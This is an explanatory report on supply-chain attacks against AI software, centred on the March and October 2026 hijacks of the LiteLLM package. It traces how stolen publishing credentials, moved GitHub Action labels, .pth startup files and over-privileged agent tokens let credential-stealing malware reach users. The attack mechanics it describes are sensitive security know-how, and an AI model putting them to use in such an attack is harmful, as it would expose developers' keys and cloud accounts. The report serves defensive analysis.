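# Supply-chain risk in AI development when a maintainer's account is hijacked or a project is sold

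## How AI developers come to rely on other people's code and models

A software supply chain consists of all the code, tools and services from other people that go into a program before anyone uses it. In AI development that chain is long. The developers of a chatbot write a small part of its software and take the rest from public collections, where almost anyone can publish and downloads usually cost nothing. In a supply-chain attack, someone puts harmful code into a component that many people already use, and the victims install it themselves in the course of ordinary work. Often the attacker first gains control of the component, for instance by breaking into the account of the person who looks after it or by buying the whole project. (The US government's designation of the AI company Anthropic as a "supply-chain risk" is a separate matter, a procurement dispute over military use of the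 company's models.)

A package is published software that developers install and reuse in other programs. Its maintainer is the person or small team with the right to change the project and publish its releases. Maintainers upload packages to a registry, a public service that stores and distributes them. Most AI software uses Python, whose registry is the Python Package Index (PyPI). The registry for JavaScript is npm. PyPI holds nearly 640,000 packages, according to *CHASE* (2026), a study of malicious packages. A dependency is a package that a program needs. Dependencies can have their own dependencies, which are installed without the program's developer choosing them.

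### From the install command to the running program

A small company might want a program that answers staff questions about company documents. The program would send each question to a paid AI model over the internet. To check that the model's replies have the right form, the developer types `pip install pydantic` to install a package common in AI projects.

The installer, pip, looks up the package's name on PyPI. The *Dependency Resolution* page of pip's manual describes how pip then takes the most recent version of the package, reads its list of dependencies, and does the same for each of them. If two versions are incompatible, pip goes back and tries an older version of one of the packages. Developers can limit which versions pip may choose, but the rule they set is often loose. For example, `pydantic>=2.0` permits every release from 2.0 onwards, including future ones. Whoever can publish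 the next release therefore decides what code the next fresh installation will download. This also applies to indirect dependencies with equally loose rules.

Developers can instead pin a dependency, which means fixing it to one exact version. A stricter form of pinning also records the file's hash, a fingerprint calculated from its contents, and pip then refuses any file with a different fingerprint. This check is optional, and pip's *Secure installs* warns that by default the installer makes no checks against remote tampering. PyPI sends a hash with each download link, but that only catches damaged downloads, since anyone able to replace the file at the source could replace the hash too.

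*Small World with High Risks*, a 2019 study of npm by Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, pointed out that a project that pins its dependencies also misses security fixes until someone updates the pinned versions. FutureSearch, an AI company, noted after one hijack that a lock file (the complete list of pinned versions) protects a developer's own builds but not people who install that developer's library, because their installers read the library's loose version rule and fetch the latest release.

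Then the code runs. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why Installing a Python Package Can Run Code* lists four openings:

- Some packages arrive as source code, and pip runs the package's own build program during installation.
- Any package can run code when a program imports it, which is the normal way to use a package.
- A package can leave behind a small file ending in `.pth`, and Python will execute certain lines in it every time Python starts, even if nobody ever imports the package.
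- A package can add a module called `sitecustomize` or `usercustomize`, which Python also loads at startup.

In all four cases the code has the permissions of the person who ran the command, so it can read whatever that person can, including passwords and API keys (secret strings that a program sends to a paid service to identify the account to charge). Packages are not isolated from one another. Zimmermann and colleagues observed the same about npm, where any third-party package has the full privileges of the application. A tiny utility four levels down the dependency tree can therefore read the same secrets as the main program.

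The company's program also needs a small open model that converts documents into numbers so that a search can find the relevant pages. The developer gets one from a model hub, a public service that hosts trained models. Hugging Face, the largest hub, had 687,653 models with at least one download and one "like" from a user in January 2025, according to *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026). Downloading a model can be as risky as installing a package, because some model files contain code that runs when the model is loaded. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) recounts that researchers reported about a hundred such malicious models on Hugging Face in February 2024. The paper adds that nobody can tell how a model will behave by inspecting the numbers inside it, whereas a programmer can read a script to see what it does.

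### The published file and the public source code

Much of this software is open source, so anyone can read the code on a site such as GitHub. The installed software can differ from that code, because pip usually installs a finished file that somebody has to make and upload to the registry. In most larger projects, an automated system called a build pipeline tests, builds and publishes the software. The pipeline has traditionally logged in to the registry with a publishing token, a stored secret that lets anyone who has a copy publish releases without a password.

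A package registry does not have to check that an uploaded package matches its source code. Zimmermann and colleagues noted that npm did not require a link to a public repository, and that the people who wrote the code in a repository might not have the right to publish it on npm. On PyPI, the Python registry, about 22.5% of libraries give no repository address, and 12.9% of the GitHub addresses given by other libraries are out of date, according to figures in *Investigating Notable Metadata Practices in PyPI Libraries* (2026).

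In December 2024, an attacker added a program that mined cryptocurrency on users' machines to four PyPI releases of Ultralytics, a widely used package for recognising objects in images. The program was not in the public GitHub repository, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2024-154* (2024), an entry in a database of software vulnerabilities. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) describes two rounds. In the first, the attacker tampered with a cache of temporary files that the project's build pipeline reused, which caused the pipeline itself to build and publish the malicious releases. In the second, the attacker used an old publishing token that the pipeline could still access. The project had already moved to trusted publishing, which replaces stored tokens with short-lived credentials, but apparently nobody had cancelled the old token.

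According to Nguyen and colleagues, developers on GitHub began reporting a "PyPI discrepancy", and developers of other projects that depended on Ultralytics noticed the mining independently.

One way to automate that comparison is to rebuild every release from its public source and flag those that differ. *No Snake Oil* (Dietrich and White, 2026) tried this on 10,449 releases of popular Python packages, leaving out those with compiled parts. The better of its two rebuilding tools built 68% of the releases, but only 15.4% of the files it built matched the published file byte for byte. For the other tool, the figure was 19.1%. Most of the differences they examined were harmless, such as a record of which build tool version made the file. When they discounted such differences and looked only at rebuilds whose source code clearly matched, 60.2% and 78.9% counted as equivalent. That still leaves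 too many unexplained mismatches for a mismatch alone to be good evidence of an attack.

### How many people one installation trusts

In the best-known count of these dependencies, which uses data up to April 2018, Zimmermann and colleagues found that installing an average npm package meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. They estimated that vetting about 140 of the more than 150,000 maintainers would have halved the risk from compromised accounts.

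*Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026) gives more recent figures for Python, based on 39 common libraries for which the research team had written replacements without dependencies. Installing all 39 brought in a total of 88 packages and 1.46 million lines of code, and 128 PyPI accounts could publish new versions of those packages. pydantic alone, the package from the install command above, involved five packages and 14 accounts. A scan found no known vulnerabilities in the installed versions, but it could not show what the 128 account holders might publish next.

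These numbers aren't directly comparable with those from 2019, because one is an average over a whole registry and the other is a total for a hand-picked set. Python's dependency trees do seem smaller than npm's, though. *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?* (Arafat, 2025) found that 50 popular npm projects needed an average of 83.7 packages each, while 50 popular PyPI projects needed 10.2, although the npm count includes tools that only the project's own developers need.

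A complete AI system combines many projects. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference set of 48 open-source projects, covering everything from data collection to serving a model, each with documented use in production. The 48 projects declare 4,664 packages as direct dependencies. Including indirect dependencies brings the total to 11,508, and these packages add nearly four lines of code for every line in the chosen projects. The true total is higher because the researchers did not trace indirect dependencies for the parts written in C and C++. Few companies run all 48 projects, so these figures describe the field better than they describe a typical installation.

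Many dependency trees contain the same packages. *ADK Arena* (2026) examined 51 development kits for AI agents, which are programs in which a model carries out tasks by itself, and found that a breaking change in the package pydantic would affect 75% of the kits. A malicious release of pydantic could reach any of those kits whose version rules accept it. The study also found that 74% of the dependencies between kits were undeclared, meaning that a kit's code uses another kit that its dependency list does not mention. A company that checks only the declared lists will miss these dependencies.

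### Who maintains the packages, and on what pay

Most maintainers of the open-source software that AI developers rely on are unpaid, if open source as a whole is any guide. Tidelift, a company that pays maintainers, surveyed more than 400 of them in mid-2024, and 60% described themselves as unpaid hobbyists (*60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work*). Help Net Security's *Paid open-source maintainers spend more time on security* divides that 60% into the 44% of maintainers who would have liked to earn something and the 16% who preferred not to. Maintenance was an explicit part of a salaried job for 24%, and 25% received some income from donation programmes.

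The survey was not about AI, and AI packages come from many kinds of producers. Some are the official products of well-funded companies. Others come from start-ups with a handful of staff, such as LiteLLM, a package that gives programs one common way to call many companies' models. DepScope's *litellm*, an automatically generated listing, shows 11 contributors over a year but a single maintainer account on PyPI. Such listings can be wrong, so this is only a rough indication. There is also some evidence that the maintainers of heavily used packages are looking for money. According to *Analyzing the Usage of Donation Platforms for PyPI Libraries* (2025), Python libraries that others depend on are more likely to carry a donation link than libraries that nobody depends on, though a link doesn't show that a maintainer receives any money.

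### What attackers want from AI tools

The machines that run AI tools hold unusually valuable secrets. A thief with a key to a paid model can run up someone else's bill, and keys to a cloud account give access to rented processors and often to stored training data. LiteLLM is an obvious target because its users may keep keys for several model providers in one place. Attackers who hijacked it in March 2026 took API keys, cloud credentials and database passwords, according to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a post on the Mozilla.ai blog.

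More AI packages had malicious releases that spring. isotope13's *Supply-Chain Attack Compendium*, an unsigned but detailed chronology, lists xinference, which runs open models, on April 22; lightning, which people use to train models, on April 30; and mistralai, the package for calling the French company Mistral's models, on May 12. All three releases stole credentials. In April, malware in a hijacked tool from the password manager Bitwarden searched for credentials for Anthropic's Claude models as well as the usual cloud keys. Sonatype's *A History of Software Supply Chain Attacks*, a security vendor's timeline, lists a later case in October 2026, a hijacked npm release of the AI tool TensorLake.

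Publishing tokens are worth stealing because the developer who installs one package often maintains another. Several of the 2026 attacks used tokens from victims' machines to publish further malicious releases under the victims' names.

### Four ways control can change

An outsider can gain control of a project by theft, sale or gift. Theft is hijacking in the ordinary sense. An attacker obtains a maintainer's password or publishing token, or tampers with the build pipeline, and publishes without the owner's consent. In a sale, the buyer pays for the project's name, its users and the right to send them updates. In a gift, a maintainer who is tired or short of time gives publishing rights to a volunteer. Zimmermann and colleagues distinguished stolen accounts from packages whose maintainers agreed to let an attacker in. The distinction matters for defence because stronger passwords and login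 checks make theft harder but do not prevent a sale or a gift, where the new owner logs in with rights the old owner granted.

The fourth way is to claim a name that has become free, which requires neither a break-in nor an agreement. PyPI's formal policy, PEP 541, lets a new maintainer take over the name of an abandoned package. The policy has legitimate uses, but programs that still request the old name will then receive the new owner's code. E-mail domains can also lapse. *Analyzing the Availability of E-Mail Addresses for PyPI Libraries* (2026) cites earlier work on npm maintainers whose addresses used expired domains. Anyone could register such a domain for a small fee, receive the maintainer's mail and ask the registry to reset the password, unless the account had some further protection. The four categories can therefore overlap, since claiming a free domain can lead to a hijacked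 account.

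## LiteLLM, March 2026: a publishing token stolen through a security scanner

On March 24, 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP used stolen publishing credentials to release two malicious versions of LiteLLM. It probably got the credentials through a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran on their own software. The group did not break into PyPI or change LiteLLM's public source code.

LiteLLM lets a program call more than 100 models using OpenAI's request format, according to TechRadar. A developer can build it into a single program as a library, or an organisation can run it as a gateway, a server that forwards requests from all the organisation's programs. The gateway needs an account key for every model provider the organisation pays, so one installation can hold many keys. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) estimates that people and automated systems install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million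 times a week.

### From the scanner to the publishing token

The scanner was Trivy, an open-source tool from Aqua Security that looks for known vulnerabilities. Thousands of projects run it in their build pipelines. Trend Micro explains that a scanner needs broad read access, including to configuration files and environment variables (named values that a program receives when it starts, which often hold passwords and keys). Anyone who takes over the scanner gets the same access.

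On February 27 an intruder exploited an automated workflow in the Trivy project and copied credentials from it. Aqua disclosed the theft on March 1 and began replacing the credentials, but did not cancel all the old ones at the same time. At least one account stayed usable while Aqua was issuing new secrets, according to *TeamPCP Campaign Timeline* (2026), a reconstruction by the threat intelligence firm CloudSEK. If that account could read the new secrets, replacing the old ones achieved little. CloudSEK also cautions that the February break-in may have been opportunistic, since some of the activity looked like a bot searching GitHub for any vulnerable project.

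On March 19 the attackers used the access they still had to publish a malicious release, Trivy 0.69.4. They also tampered with two add-ons that run Trivy in GitHub's build pipelines. Developers choose an add-on's version by its label, and whoever controls the project can move a label to different code. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the attackers moved 76 of the 77 labels on one add-on and all seven on the other. Projects that used a label to select an old, trusted version then received the malicious code. That code searched the machine for secrets before running the ordinary scan, so the job could finish as usual.

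LiteLLM's pipeline was poorly protected against this attack. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), acknowledged that it installed the Trivy scanner without pinning it. Every step of the pipeline ran in one shared environment, so the scanner could read secrets intended for other steps, including long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI. According to Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, the scanning job could access more than 230 secrets, including cloud keys, database addresses and a key for each model provider that LiteLLM works with.

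Dholakia and Jaff believe that a compromised copy of Trivy ran during a scan and read the publishing credentials. PyPI also traces the theft to Trivy, but nobody has publicly proved the exact step. Boost Security checked the pipeline's logs and found that every run it sampled between March 19 and March 24 had installed Trivy 0.69.3, which was clean. LiteLLM did not use the add-on with the moved labels either. The remaining possibility is that some other job, or a developer working on a laptop, fetched a malicious copy directly from GitHub or as a Docker image (a ready-made bundle of a program and everything it needs). In August, CloudSEK noted that no one had yet published the job that ran the bad scanner, the token it exposed or the record of the login to PyPI.

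The remedy depends on where the theft happened. Pinning Trivy to a file hash in the pipeline would probably have stopped a theft there, but it would have made no difference to a theft from a laptop. In both cases the thieves needed a credential that still worked days later, and trusted publishing would have given them at most a short-lived one.

### Two versions with different triggers

The attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on March 24 and version 1.82.8 at 10:52. GitHub had no matching release for either. Both had higher version numbers than any genuine release, so pip would choose them wherever a project's version rule allowed.

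In version 1.82.7, the attackers hid their code in the file that runs LiteLLM's gateway, so it ran only when a program imported that file. According to FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, this version did not affect developers who used LiteLLM as a library and never loaded the gateway.

Version 1.82.8, uploaded thirteen minutes later, kept that code and added a `.pth` file, so the malware ran whenever Python started in the same environment, even for a program unrelated to LiteLLM. This extended the attack from people who ran the gateway to anyone who had the package installed, even if only as an indirect dependency.

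The malware collected much the same material in both versions. *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* (Willison, 2026) lists the files the malware read, including login keys for other machines, cloud credentials, database passwords, the history of typed commands and cryptocurrency wallets. It also took environment variables, where many developers keep their OpenAI and Anthropic keys. It encrypted what it found and sent it to the attackers' servers. Where it ran inside Kubernetes, a system that spreads programs across a group of machines, it tried to install itself on every machine in the group. CloudSEK points out that this code's presence does not show that it worked in every infected installation.

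### The crash and the closed warning

A programming mistake exposed the attack. At 10:58, six minutes after the upload of 1.82.8, a code editor on an engineer's laptop at the AI company FutureSearch started a plug-in that depended on LiteLLM and downloaded the newest version. The `.pth` file launched a second copy of Python to do the stealing. Each new copy read the same file as it started and launched another. By 11:09, about 11,000 processes had slowed the laptop severely, and the engineer forced it to restart.

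FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* reproduces the engineer's search for the cause with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. The assistant first wrongly blamed the crash on a runaway Claude Code session and classed the suspicious commands as harmless. The engineer kept asking, and at 11:40 the search turned up the malicious file. The engineer's own project was safe because it was restricted to an older version of LiteLLM. The new version came in only through the plug-in, which had a looser version rule.

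At 11:58 the engineer downloaded a fresh copy from PyPI in an isolated environment, confirmed that it contained the malicious file, and e-mailed PyPI's security team. Another user had posted a warning on LiteLLM's GitHub page ten minutes earlier.

At 12:49 the attackers closed that warning from the GitHub account of Krrish Dholakia, LiteLLM's chief executive, which they had also taken over. People could still read it, but the maintainers now appeared to have dealt with the problem. Comments such as "Thanks, that helped!" then crowded out the discussion. Boost Security collected all 334 comments and found that 293 used one of eight stock phrases.

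Most of the 123 accounts that posted the flood were not new. About 42% were at least six years old, and many had real names and a history of public projects. Boost Security infers that the accounts belonged to real developers whose login sessions the group had stolen earlier. At least 72% of the accounts had also posted in a similar flood during the Trivy incident five days before, which is good evidence that the same people ran both floods.

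Between 12:58 and 13:01 the attackers used Dholakia's account to make public 70 private repositories belonging to BerriAI, the company behind LiteLLM. Several had names that referred to customers' live systems, and one contained a private key connected with software licences. The attackers also overwrote the front pages of 182 of Dholakia's personal repositories. Closing the warning was probably more harmful to users, because they would naturally check a project's own page to see whether a release is safe. PyPI's malware button did not depend on that page. Thirteen users reported the package through it, and PyPI's staff then quarantined the package, which stops further downloads.

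### How long, and how many

Published accounts disagree about how long the malicious versions were available. The table also includes the figure from LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) and an alert from NHS Digital, the technology body of England's health service.

| Who counted | Exposure window on March 24 | Downloads of the two versions |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC | no figure |
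| FutureSearch | 46 minutes, 10:39 to 11:25 | 46,996 |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | more than 119,000 |
| NHS Digital | about 3 hours, 10:39 to 13:38 | no figure |

The shorter windows cannot be right, because FutureSearch's own engineer downloaded the malicious file from PyPI at 11:58, more than half an hour after the quarantine time in the company's later analysis. PyPI's figure is the best of the four, since PyPI imposed the quarantine and has the records. It also fits the engineer's account, because PyPI received its first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. Counting from 10:39, that is 11:58, the minute of the engineer's e-mail. LiteLLM was more cautious in its advice than in its estimate, and told users to suspect any unpinned installation up to 16:00.

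The download counts are easier to reconcile because FutureSearch searched the public download logs only for its 46-minute window, while PyPI counted the whole period. The first count is about 1,000 downloads a minute and the second about 800, so FutureSearch seems to have measured the early part of the same event. Neither figure is the number of victims, because an automated pipeline may download a package dozens of times in a day, and a copy of 1.82.7 did nothing until a program loaded the gateway.

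PyPI compared that rate with LiteLLM's normal rate of about 1,700 installations a minute and concluded that between 40% and 50% of all installations were taking whatever version was newest.

Much larger figures appeared on August 12 in a press release from CloudSEK, which had obtained a collection of files captured by the attackers. Its headline cited more than 2,500 organisations "potentially impacted" and 434,000 software pipelines (CloudSEK, 2026). OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, soon dropped the word "potentially" and gave both figures as the number affected.

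CloudSEK told The Hacker News that the 434,000 items it counted are captured files and records of data leaving a machine. Each file corresponds roughly to one run of one automated job, and the same pipeline may account for hundreds of files. CloudSEK has not removed the duplicates, so its headline was wrong, or at least very loose, in calling them "pipelines".

CloudSEK identified the 2,500 organisations by matching their names or internet domains to the files. It rates each match as high or medium confidence, and a high rating requires the organisation's own domain to appear in the captured data. NVIDIA, Cisco and Siemens are on the list. Being listed does not prove that anyone used an organisation's credentials, and CloudSEK would not tell The Hacker News whether any organisations disputed being listed. In a sample of 35 high-confidence entries, CloudSEK recorded exposed secrets for 31.

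It is also unclear how much of this data came from the LiteLLM compromise. The files come largely from build pipelines, where the malicious Trivy code had been collecting secrets since March 19. The August figures are therefore better read as a rough measure of the wider campaign, and can't be treated as a later, larger estimate of what the download counts measure.

### Why the official Docker image escaped

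People who ran the official Docker image of LiteLLM's gateway were unaffected. The image's build instructions pin every dependency, so nothing in it pulled the new releases from PyPI. Users who built their own images that day with a plain `pip install litellm` did not have this protection.

LiteLLM's developers pinned the dependencies that went into the product but not the scanner that inspected it. Most of the packages that relied on LiteLLM were also exposed. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend directly on it, and 88% of them had version rules that accepted the malicious releases. The largest group, 1,388 packages, set a minimum version and no maximum. Anyone who freshly installed one of those packages during the attack could have received the malware, even if they had never heard of LiteLLM.

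A waiting period would also have kept developers from installing the malicious versions. PyPI's incident report recommends that developers refuse any release less than about three days old, and both versions were gone within hours. Such a rule relies on somebody else installing the release and noticing the problem, as FutureSearch's engineer did here.

FutureSearch argues that trusted publishing would have prevented the attack, since a stolen token would have been useless without control of the build pipeline. That is probably true of the attack as it happened, but the attackers also controlled the chief executive's GitHub account and might have been able to start a release from there. After the incident, LiteLLM adopted trusted publishing and rebuilt its pipeline with separate environments. But in October it was hijacked again, and the new pipeline published the malicious release.

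### Mercor and the other known victims

Mercor, a company that supplies training data to AI laboratories, is the best-known victim of the malicious LiteLLM releases. According to The Hacker News, Mercor said that the releases had affected it and that it had contained unauthorised activity. Such a supplier may hold material from several competing laboratories, so a break-in there worries people beyond its own staff and customers. Mercor's statement confirms an intrusion, but neither it nor CloudSEK's list of possible exposures establishes that any laboratory's data was taken.

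Other confirmed losses came directly through Trivy, not LiteLLM. Checkmarx, another security company, said intruders used credentials from the Trivy attack to get into its GitHub repositories and publish more malicious software from them. CERT-EU, the security team of the EU institutions, concluded with high confidence that the attackers had also entered a European Commission cloud account through Trivy. The attackers copied about 91.7 gigabytes of compressed data.

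FutureSearch reported little damage, but its engineer still had to treat every key on the laptop as stolen. Most people who had installed version 1.82.8 likewise had to find, cancel and replace every password and key that their machine could read, usually without knowing whether the thieves had received them.

Some organisations did not do so. TechRadar reported in August that some of the stolen credentials still worked nearly five months after the theft.

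### The FBI warning and the arrests

TeamPCP emerged in late 2025. Krebs (2026), in *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia*, says the group inserted malicious code into hundreds of open-source tools. Krebs also quotes the journalist Andy Greenberg, who describes a cycle in which the group uses credentials stolen through each hijacked tool to hijack the next. The group also hijacked telnyx, a Python package for a telecommunications service, and PyPI says this also happened through Trivy.

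The FBI's July 2 alert, *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026), describes large-scale attacks through widely used developer and security tools. A longer extract in HSToday's *FBI Warns of TeamPCP Supply Chain Attacks Impacting Widely Used Software Tools* adds that the group extorted victims, published their names on a leak site and worked with other criminal groups. The FBI expects those partners to keep using stolen credentials long after the first theft. It advised organisations to replace any pipeline secrets, publishing tokens and cloud credentials that were accessible during the attacks.

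On August 26 Australian police charged two men from Western Australia, aged 21 and 23, with a combined 14 offences. Police allege that both were "principal participants" in TeamPCP and were paid in cryptocurrency (Martin, 2026, *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*). The younger man faces eight of the charges, including unauthorised modification of data and dealing with the proceeds of crime. The charges remain allegations and concern the campaign as a whole.

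After the arrests, Otto (2026) wrote in *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged* that the attacks had compromised more than 1,000 organisations, but Vicens (2026) wrote in *Australian police arrest two men accused of widespread open-source software hacking* that the malicious code had "potentially compromised" that many. Vicens's wording is safer, because nobody has yet published a count of organisations in which the attackers are known to have used what they stole.

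## LiteLLM, October 2026: a second hijack after the release process was hardened

LiteLLM paused all releases after the March hijack and resumed on March 30 with version 1.83.0, the first release from a rebuilt pipeline called CI/CD v2. Less than seven months later, the new pipeline built, signed and published malware.

The redesign addressed the weaknesses behind the March theft. In the new pipeline, unit tests and security scans run in isolated environments, and testing and releases use separate repositories. LiteLLM adopted trusted publishing and began signing its Docker images with Cosign, which lets users check whether an image carries the company's signature. It also made the version labels on Docker releases permanent, to stop anyone from moving an old label to different contents.

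Dholakia and Jaff also said that within three days of the March attack, the company had deleted or replaced every affected key and deleted about 6,000 open branches. A branch is a parallel copy of a project's code in which developers prepare changes, and an attacker who can write to one may be able to run code in the build pipeline. Dholakia and Jaff planned to add a waiting period before the pipeline adopted new versions of the packages it used.

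Google's Mandiant team investigated the March break-in, and an outside security firm, Veria Labs, audited the gateway and reviewed the changes to the pipeline. A bug bounty programme offered payment for reports of supply-chain weaknesses and ways to get into the gateway without a login. This work uncovered a flaw that let attackers bypass the login in installations that used an optional setting, and another in the code that checks users' API keys. But these were flaws in the software that customers run, and auditing that software does little to check how a company's staff handle their own keys.

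According to Dholakia and Jaff, the new signatures were meant to protect users even if someone published a release with stolen registry credentials, as the March attackers had done. That scenario did not include an attacker who could control the pipeline, even though the March attackers had also taken over the chief executive's GitHub account.

### The key that nobody cancelled

On May 27, someone at LiteLLM uploaded a configuration file to a public GitHub repository. The file contained the master key to the company's own installation of LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental tool for running AI agents that write code and submit it to GitHub as proposed changes. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) reports that the company quickly noticed the mistake, overwrote the upload and flagged the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master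 key.

A key in a public file stays exposed after the file is overwritten, because anyone who copied the key still has it and GitHub can keep the earlier version available at its own address. Jensen and Wang's analysis links to the earlier version of this file, and the key kept working for 136 days after the overwrite.

On October 10, an attacker who has not been publicly identified used the key to enter the Agent Platform and found a GitHub token there. LiteLLM had given the agents this token so they could submit code changes, which requires only limited access to a few repositories. But the token came from the account of the GitHub organisation's owner, and it carried the owner's rights over every repository because nobody had restricted it or created a separate account for the agents.

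The owner's login protection made no difference. GitHub normally asks an owner to confirm their identity again before certain sensitive actions, but Jensen and Wang explain that GitHub issues tokens for its command-line tool after the two-factor check and exempts them from those requests.

### From one token to the release pipeline

The attacker collected more credentials the same evening. According to a timeline in The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), the attacker added code to throwaway branches in two of the company's repositories at about 22:11 UTC. The code made the build system run jobs that sent its secrets to an outside address. Minutes later the attacker deleted the records of both jobs. The spring clear-out of old branches did not prevent this, because the owner's token could create new ones.

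The stolen secrets included GitHub tokens belonging to two engineers with maintainer rights. It is hard to see why the build system could read them when one of LiteLLM's stated principles for the new pipeline was to give it access to fewer secrets. The company had removed the long-lived PyPI credential but apparently left personal tokens that together were enough to start and approve a release.

The attacker also took tokens for several other internal systems and searched those systems mainly for keys to paid AI models. Nobody at LiteLLM seems to have noticed any of this in the eleven days before the malicious release.

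The repository that controls releases was better protected, and only a few people could approve changes to it. The attacker first proposed a change that would make the release pipeline fetch LiteLLM's code from somewhere else, but could not get it approved. On October 21, the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the repository's protections and push the change through.

The pipeline now took its source from `Berri-AI/litellm` instead of the genuine repository, `BerriAI/litellm`, which has no hyphen. The rest of the release process worked as designed, but on the wrong code. PyPI accepted the package because it came from LiteLLM's registered pipeline, and the Docker images received LiteLLM's real signature. A user who checked that signature would have found nothing wrong, because it showed only who had signed the image and couldn't show whether the contents were safe.

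### The relaxed approval rule

The attacker still had to start a release and get it approved. Normally, an authorised engineer starts each release and a special account approves it. That account is locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, so a thief with stolen tokens cannot use it from elsewhere.

Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed the rule because it wanted to publish more often for a while and add bug fixes to older versions. Any two engineers could now publish a release, with one starting it and the other approving it. The attacker had two engineers' tokens and used one for each step.

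Requiring approval from two engineers protects against one careless or dishonest employee, but much less against someone who has stolen both engineers' credentials from the same place. An approval made with the office device was reasonable evidence that someone with access to the office had agreed, whereas an approval under the temporary rule showed only that someone held a second token.

Still, the relaxed rule probably mattered less than the timing suggests. Jensen and Wang note that the attacker could have used the owner's token to loosen or remove the original rule anyway. They believe the attacker used the engineers' tokens to avoid conspicuous entries in the audit log, GitHub's record of administrative actions. That is plausible, although the attacker had just created such entries by disabling the repository's protections. Under the original rule, the attacker would have had to create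 one more, which would have helped only if somebody had been watching the log. The attacker may have noticed the rule change and acted on it, or the timing may have been luck.

### The morning of October 21

The attack happened before dawn in California, where LiteLLM has its office. This timeline combines times from Jensen and Wang with those from The Hacker News.

| UTC | California | Event |
|---|---|---|
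| 10:08 to 11:08 | 3:08 to 4:08 | The attacker overrides the protections and changes the source |
| 11:39 to 11:40 | 4:39 to 4:40 | The pipeline publishes LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI |
| 11:46 | 4:46 | The pipeline publishes the Docker images |
| 11:53 to 11:54 | 4:53 to 4:54 | The attacker deletes records of the release jobs |
| 12:06 | 5:06 | Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reports the attack |
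| shortly before 13:00 | shortly before 6:00 | LiteLLM learns of the malicious release |
| 13:23 | 6:23 | PyPI quarantines the release |
| 14:20 | 7:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing or redirecting the Docker labels |

Machluf reported the upload less than half an hour after it happened, but LiteLLM didn't learn of it for nearly another hour. The company then had to wake the people with access to its Docker registry, so the Docker images stayed up longest. The exposure lasted about an hour and three quarters on PyPI and just over two and a half hours for Docker.

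The March attack did not affect the official Docker image, but in October the image was malicious. Anyone who fetched `v1.107.0`, `latest`, `main-latest` or `main-stable` while those labels pointed to it downloaded the malware. Permanent version labels could not prevent this, because 1.107.0 was a new version and a label such as `latest` has to move with each release. According to LiteLLM, customers running its private enterprise release were unaffected.

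Other users could have protected themselves by pinning an earlier version or Docker image. The three-day waiting period PyPI had recommended after March would also have kept the package out, because PyPI quarantined it within two hours.

### What the malware took

The package contained two malicious files that ran every time Python started. *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) identifies one as a `.pth` file that stole credentials and the other as a `sitecustomize` module that opened a backdoor, a hidden way for the attacker to run further commands on the machine.

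According to Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, the malware searched for cloud credentials, passwords saved in the browser, build pipeline secrets and login tokens for AI coding tools. It also read the model providers' keys from the gateway's database. It sent the stolen data to a domain whose name imitated LiteLLM's.

*LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, tells users to delete the malicious files before using pip to install the clean version, 1.106.2. Pip is itself a Python program, so starting it with the files still in place would run the malware again. Users also had to replace every secret that the machine could reach.

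Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. The article also says that the attack is believed to have hit "tens of thousands of users", but the download count alone cannot establish this. The count equals roughly 470 downloads a minute, compared with about 800 in March. The lower rate could mean that more users had begun to pin LiteLLM, or that Wiz and PyPI counted differently.

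Within about four and a half hours of the upload, Wiz saw the attacker trying stolen credentials for Amazon's cloud service to find out which AI models the accounts could use. Wiz said this matched "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI models through someone else's cloud account at the owner's expense. The activity also fits the attacker's search for model keys inside LiteLLM's own systems.

By then the package had been off PyPI for almost three hours. Quarantining a package doesn't protect credentials that have already been stolen, so users who waited until the next day to replace their keys may have been too late. As of October 26, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach, and the total harm is unknown.

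### Technical faults and management faults

LiteLLM's first explanation was partly wrong. On the evening of October 21, LiteLLM said that it believed it had identified the chain of events, and that the attacker had needed to defeat "multiple independent security controls". According to the Korean summary, the company thought at the time that the developers' GitHub tokens had come from the logs of an internal LiteLLM installation exposed to the internet. It had not yet confirmed how the attacker first got in. Two days later, Jensen and Wang traced the break-in to the master key from May. LiteLLM left the earlier text online and added a correction.

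The later analysis showed that the controls were not independent. The owner's token could override both the release repository's protections and the approval rule, and the attacker had also used it to steal the engineers' tokens. The controls were therefore effectively a single barrier, which the attacker breached on October 10.

Several of the faults were technical:

- LiteLLM gave an experimental tool a token with the owner's full rights.
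- The build system let code on a new branch read engineers' personal tokens.
- An owner could disable the release repository's protections without anyone else's agreement.

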